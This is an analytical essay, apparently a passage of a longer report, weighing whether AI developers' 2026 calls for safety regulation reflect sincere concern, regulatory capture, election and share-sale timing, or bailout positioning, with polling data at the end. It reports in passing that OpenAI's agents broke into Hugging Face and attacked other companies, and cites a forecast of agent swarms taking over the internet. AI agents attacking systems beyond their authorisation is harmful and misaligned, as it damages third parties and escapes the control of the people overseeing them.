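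Erickson develops the accusation in The Patriot Post. He argues that audits are fixed costs, while legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so a company trying to protect itself would ask for audits and keep quiet about liability. He notes that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. Whether a company addresses liability is a good test, and Amodei did better on it in November, when he wrote that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability.

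Erickson also traces money from Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, to groups that campaign for AI safety. The connections are real, but they fit two explanations equally well. The investors may be funding campaigners to help Anthropic, or they may have funded both because they were worried about AI. Erickson also writes that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it. He discloses that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column, including the accusation of an orchestrated campaign, after he asked it to pull the threads together. Chatbots will usually find a way to connect facts when asked to.

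### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler gave the capture argument its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule takes $5 from each of 100 million customers and gives $100 million to each of five firms. The firms will spend millions of dollars lobbying for it, but hardly any customers will bother to oppose it over $5.

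Stigler listed four things that industries want from the state, and AI developers have asked for something resembling each.

| What industries want, according to Stigler | The closest request from an AI developer |
|---|---|
| **Money** | OpenAI's request for a tax credit for data centres |
| **Control over new competitors** | Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license the most powerful models |
| **Help against substitutes** | Anthropic's request for tighter limits on Chinese developers |
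| **Permission to fix prices** | Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would cover safety and pace instead of prices |

VandeHei and Allen's contrast between AI companies and other businesses is therefore too simple, since firms have often welcomed regulation. Stigler's best-known example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. But the table shows only that developers could profit from these requests, not that the requests are bad policy or that profit is the reason for them.

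Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how people with good motives and people with bad ones can support the same rule. Some American communities ban alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers quietly support it because they can sell illegal alcohol when the shops are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

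One AI company can contain both groups. A chief executive may fear a catastrophe while the company's investors mostly want protection from competitors. Both may favour compulsory audits, but their interests differ over the details. The executive would want independent auditors and a regulator that can stop a model, while the investors would be happy with expensive paperwork that never stops a large developer from releasing anything. The wording a company proposes for a rule is therefore better evidence of its motives than its speeches are.

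### Elections, share sales and bailouts

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, pointing to the midterm elections in November and the money developers and their investors stood to make from selling shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Coxon's resignation gave the companies a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money.

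A company's warning about its model can also advertise it, since a model that might take over the internet sounds very capable. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

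Others expect the companies to ask for a rescue. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis accuse executives of already trying to justify one. The best evidence is the OpenAI finance chief's 2025 remark about a government "backstop", which she quickly withdrew. Politicians have begun preparing to refuse. On 28 October, House progressives urged Congress to reject federal bailouts for AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026). Two days later, Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to support House Democrats' bill to ban such bailouts.

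In November, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected to giving corporations taxpayers' money "while healthcare is being denied to Americans" (Raw America, 2026). Eight days later, as Nvidia's shares fell, watchdog groups made a similar demand (Common Dreams, *'Not One Dollar'*, 2026). These critics mostly worry about a financial crash. A developer's request for a safety regulator is poor evidence that it plans to seek a bailout, because a regulator that delayed its products would make its debts harder to repay.

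### Keeping control and changing the subject

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but distrusts his plan. He argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any of them if they get in its way. He expects pay to be one reason embedded evaluators fail. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic.

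Karpf compares AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned large fees from Enron, but METR, the best-known evaluator, takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so that part of the comparison doesn't fit. His point about evaluators going on to work for developers is harder to answer, although many government regulators also go on to work for the companies they supervised.

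Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings distract people from what AI is already doing. She told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News republished, that talk of existential risk means "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", and noted that armed forces already use AI to kill people. The article also lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and uncontrolled hacking as subjects that developers would prefer to avoid. Military AI is a better example than hacking, which doesn't belong on that list because Amodei made the attack on Hugging Face one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

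### Do the companies behave as their critics expect?

These interpretations predict different conduct.

| If the appeals are mainly... | companies should... |
|---|---|
| **a sincere warning** | accept real losses, and ask for the same rules in private as in public |
| **regulatory capture** | favour rules that burden small rivals, and resist exemptions for them |
| **positioning for elections and share sales** | lose interest once these are over |
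| **preparation for a bailout** | seek guarantees and protection from lawsuits |
| **a way to stay in charge** | prefer voluntary rules and evaluators they choose themselves |
| **a distraction** | avoid disputes over present harms |

Campaign money is the clearest sign that the industry has no common plan. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

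Anthropic is therefore paying for roughly the policies it recommends. Brockman helped fund opponents of strict AI laws about a year before he signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, though he gave the money personally and may have changed his mind since. Lobbying spending reveals less because disclosures don't show what a lobbyist asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent more than $26 million.

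Exemptions for small firms count against the capture theory in public, but partly support it in private. Amodei's five principles and California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, both put their main burdens on frontier developers, and would be odd choices if Anthropic wanted to drive out start-ups.

Anthropic's draft bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system, according to a post by Sacks in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California's threshold is ten times higher. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵. At $2 an hour, the computing would cost roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price keeps falling.

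Sacks is right that this threshold is too low to identify the frontier in late 2026. But he also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," so the disagreement is much smaller than his talk of a cartel suggests. Lawmakers could resolve most of it by raising the threshold regularly or adding a revenue test. Anthropic's response to such an amendment would be better evidence of its motives than either side's posts.

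The best evidence that a company's appeals are sincere is revenue it has given up, and Anthropic has more of this evidence than its competitors. It held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the cyber risk, which Amodei says hurt the company commercially. It also delayed pretraining its next models for six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. OpenAI has paused training too, but only after its agents had attacked other companies.

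Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which ended with the supply-chain designation, is also hard to explain as capture. In a CBS News interview at the time, Amodei defended Anthropic as patriotic and pointed out that it had been the first AI start-up to serve the defence community in a classified setting (Fortune, 2026).

The Commerce Department later also imposed broad export controls on Anthropic. When Axios (2026) asked Trump in June whether he saw the company or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." A company that wanted a regulator it could control would have tried harder to please this government. The dispute also counts against Shoker's theory in Anthropic's case, because the company accepted a large fight over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are both present concerns. Her theory fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI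 announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

These sacrifices had limits. Anthropic still went public in November, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. Before the offering, Karpf noted that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

Developers differ widely in their support for binding rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Meta rejects government review before release and argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the US lose its lead. Google proposes a new body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Developers would certify their own compliance with its requirements before releasing a significantly more capable model. OpenAI wants the existing federal testing centre to do more, but doesn't address whether it should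 be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to stop releases.

Karpf's criticism fits Google's plan better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's public framework suggests assigning assessors to companies at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a friendly one. But Anthropic's private draft would have let developers pay their evaluators and probably pick them, and would have let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Critics have good reason to doubt Anthropic if it asks for less in private than in public, even if the draft was only a realistic guess about what Congress would pass.

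OpenAI's position has changed more. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, under a new administration opposed to such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By November 2026 he wanted shared limits on superintelligence. The attack by OpenAI's own agents is a legitimate reason for the latest change, but nothing comparable explains the 2025 change. Altman's views seem to follow political opinion more closely than Amodei's.

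Events so far don't fit the Associated Press's theory about timing. The midterms were on 3 November and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei published his most demanding proposals eleven days later, when he could have dropped the subject. Executives may still care about the share price, because insiders usually can't sell for some months after a listing. The bailout theory fits OpenAI, which is seeking cheap financing, better than it fits Anthropic, which wants developers to remain exposed to lawsuits.

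### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Amodei expected the accusations, writing in September that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. A selfish motive would be a reason to check his claims, but it wouldn't make them false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that frontier AI is as dangerous as its developers say. If a developer would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero. If the developer is 90% likely to warn people when the danger is real and 60% likely when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 14%.

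A costly act is better evidence because fewer companies would do it without believing the warning. If a developer has a 30% chance of delaying a profitable model when the danger is real and a 10% chance otherwise, a delay should raise the estimated probability of real danger from 10% to 25%. Even a delay is mostly evidence of what the developer believes, and developers can be mistaken.

Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a good historical example. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, so it clearly stood to profit from the limits. But the chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and scientists could establish this without knowing DuPont's motives.

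Outsiders can check some claims about AI in a similar way. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that experts noted the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Cryptographers can test the mathematics whether Anthropic published it to protect people or to impress investors. Hugging Face likewise found the evidence of the July break-in on its own servers.

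Forecasts are much harder to check. Nobody inside or outside Anthropic can confirm Amodei's estimate that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His sincerity matters more here because there is less other evidence, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

The critics' interests don't settle whether their arguments are right, either. Sacks's investments don't refute his argument about fixed costs, which is sound for small firms but weak for large ones. Trump's interest in a booming economy doesn't prove that the risks are real. A reader can also accept every warning and still think the draft bill is a mistake.

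### Whom does the public trust?

Most Americans distrust both the companies and the government on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The difference is too small to say much about which they trust less.

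Pew also found that 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Many people therefore want more regulation from a government they don't trust, perhaps because they think a weak regulator is better than none.

Gallup found stronger support for rules in a survey of 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Given two options, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Gallup didn't mention China, higher prices or job losses in the question, any of which might have changed some answers. It also didn't specify who would write the rules, so the result doesn't show support for Anthropic's proposals or anybody else's.

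The public was still wary of AI in 2026. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite. All three polls came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the autumn's appeals. Those events may have made people more worried about AI, but gave them little reason to trust the companies more.
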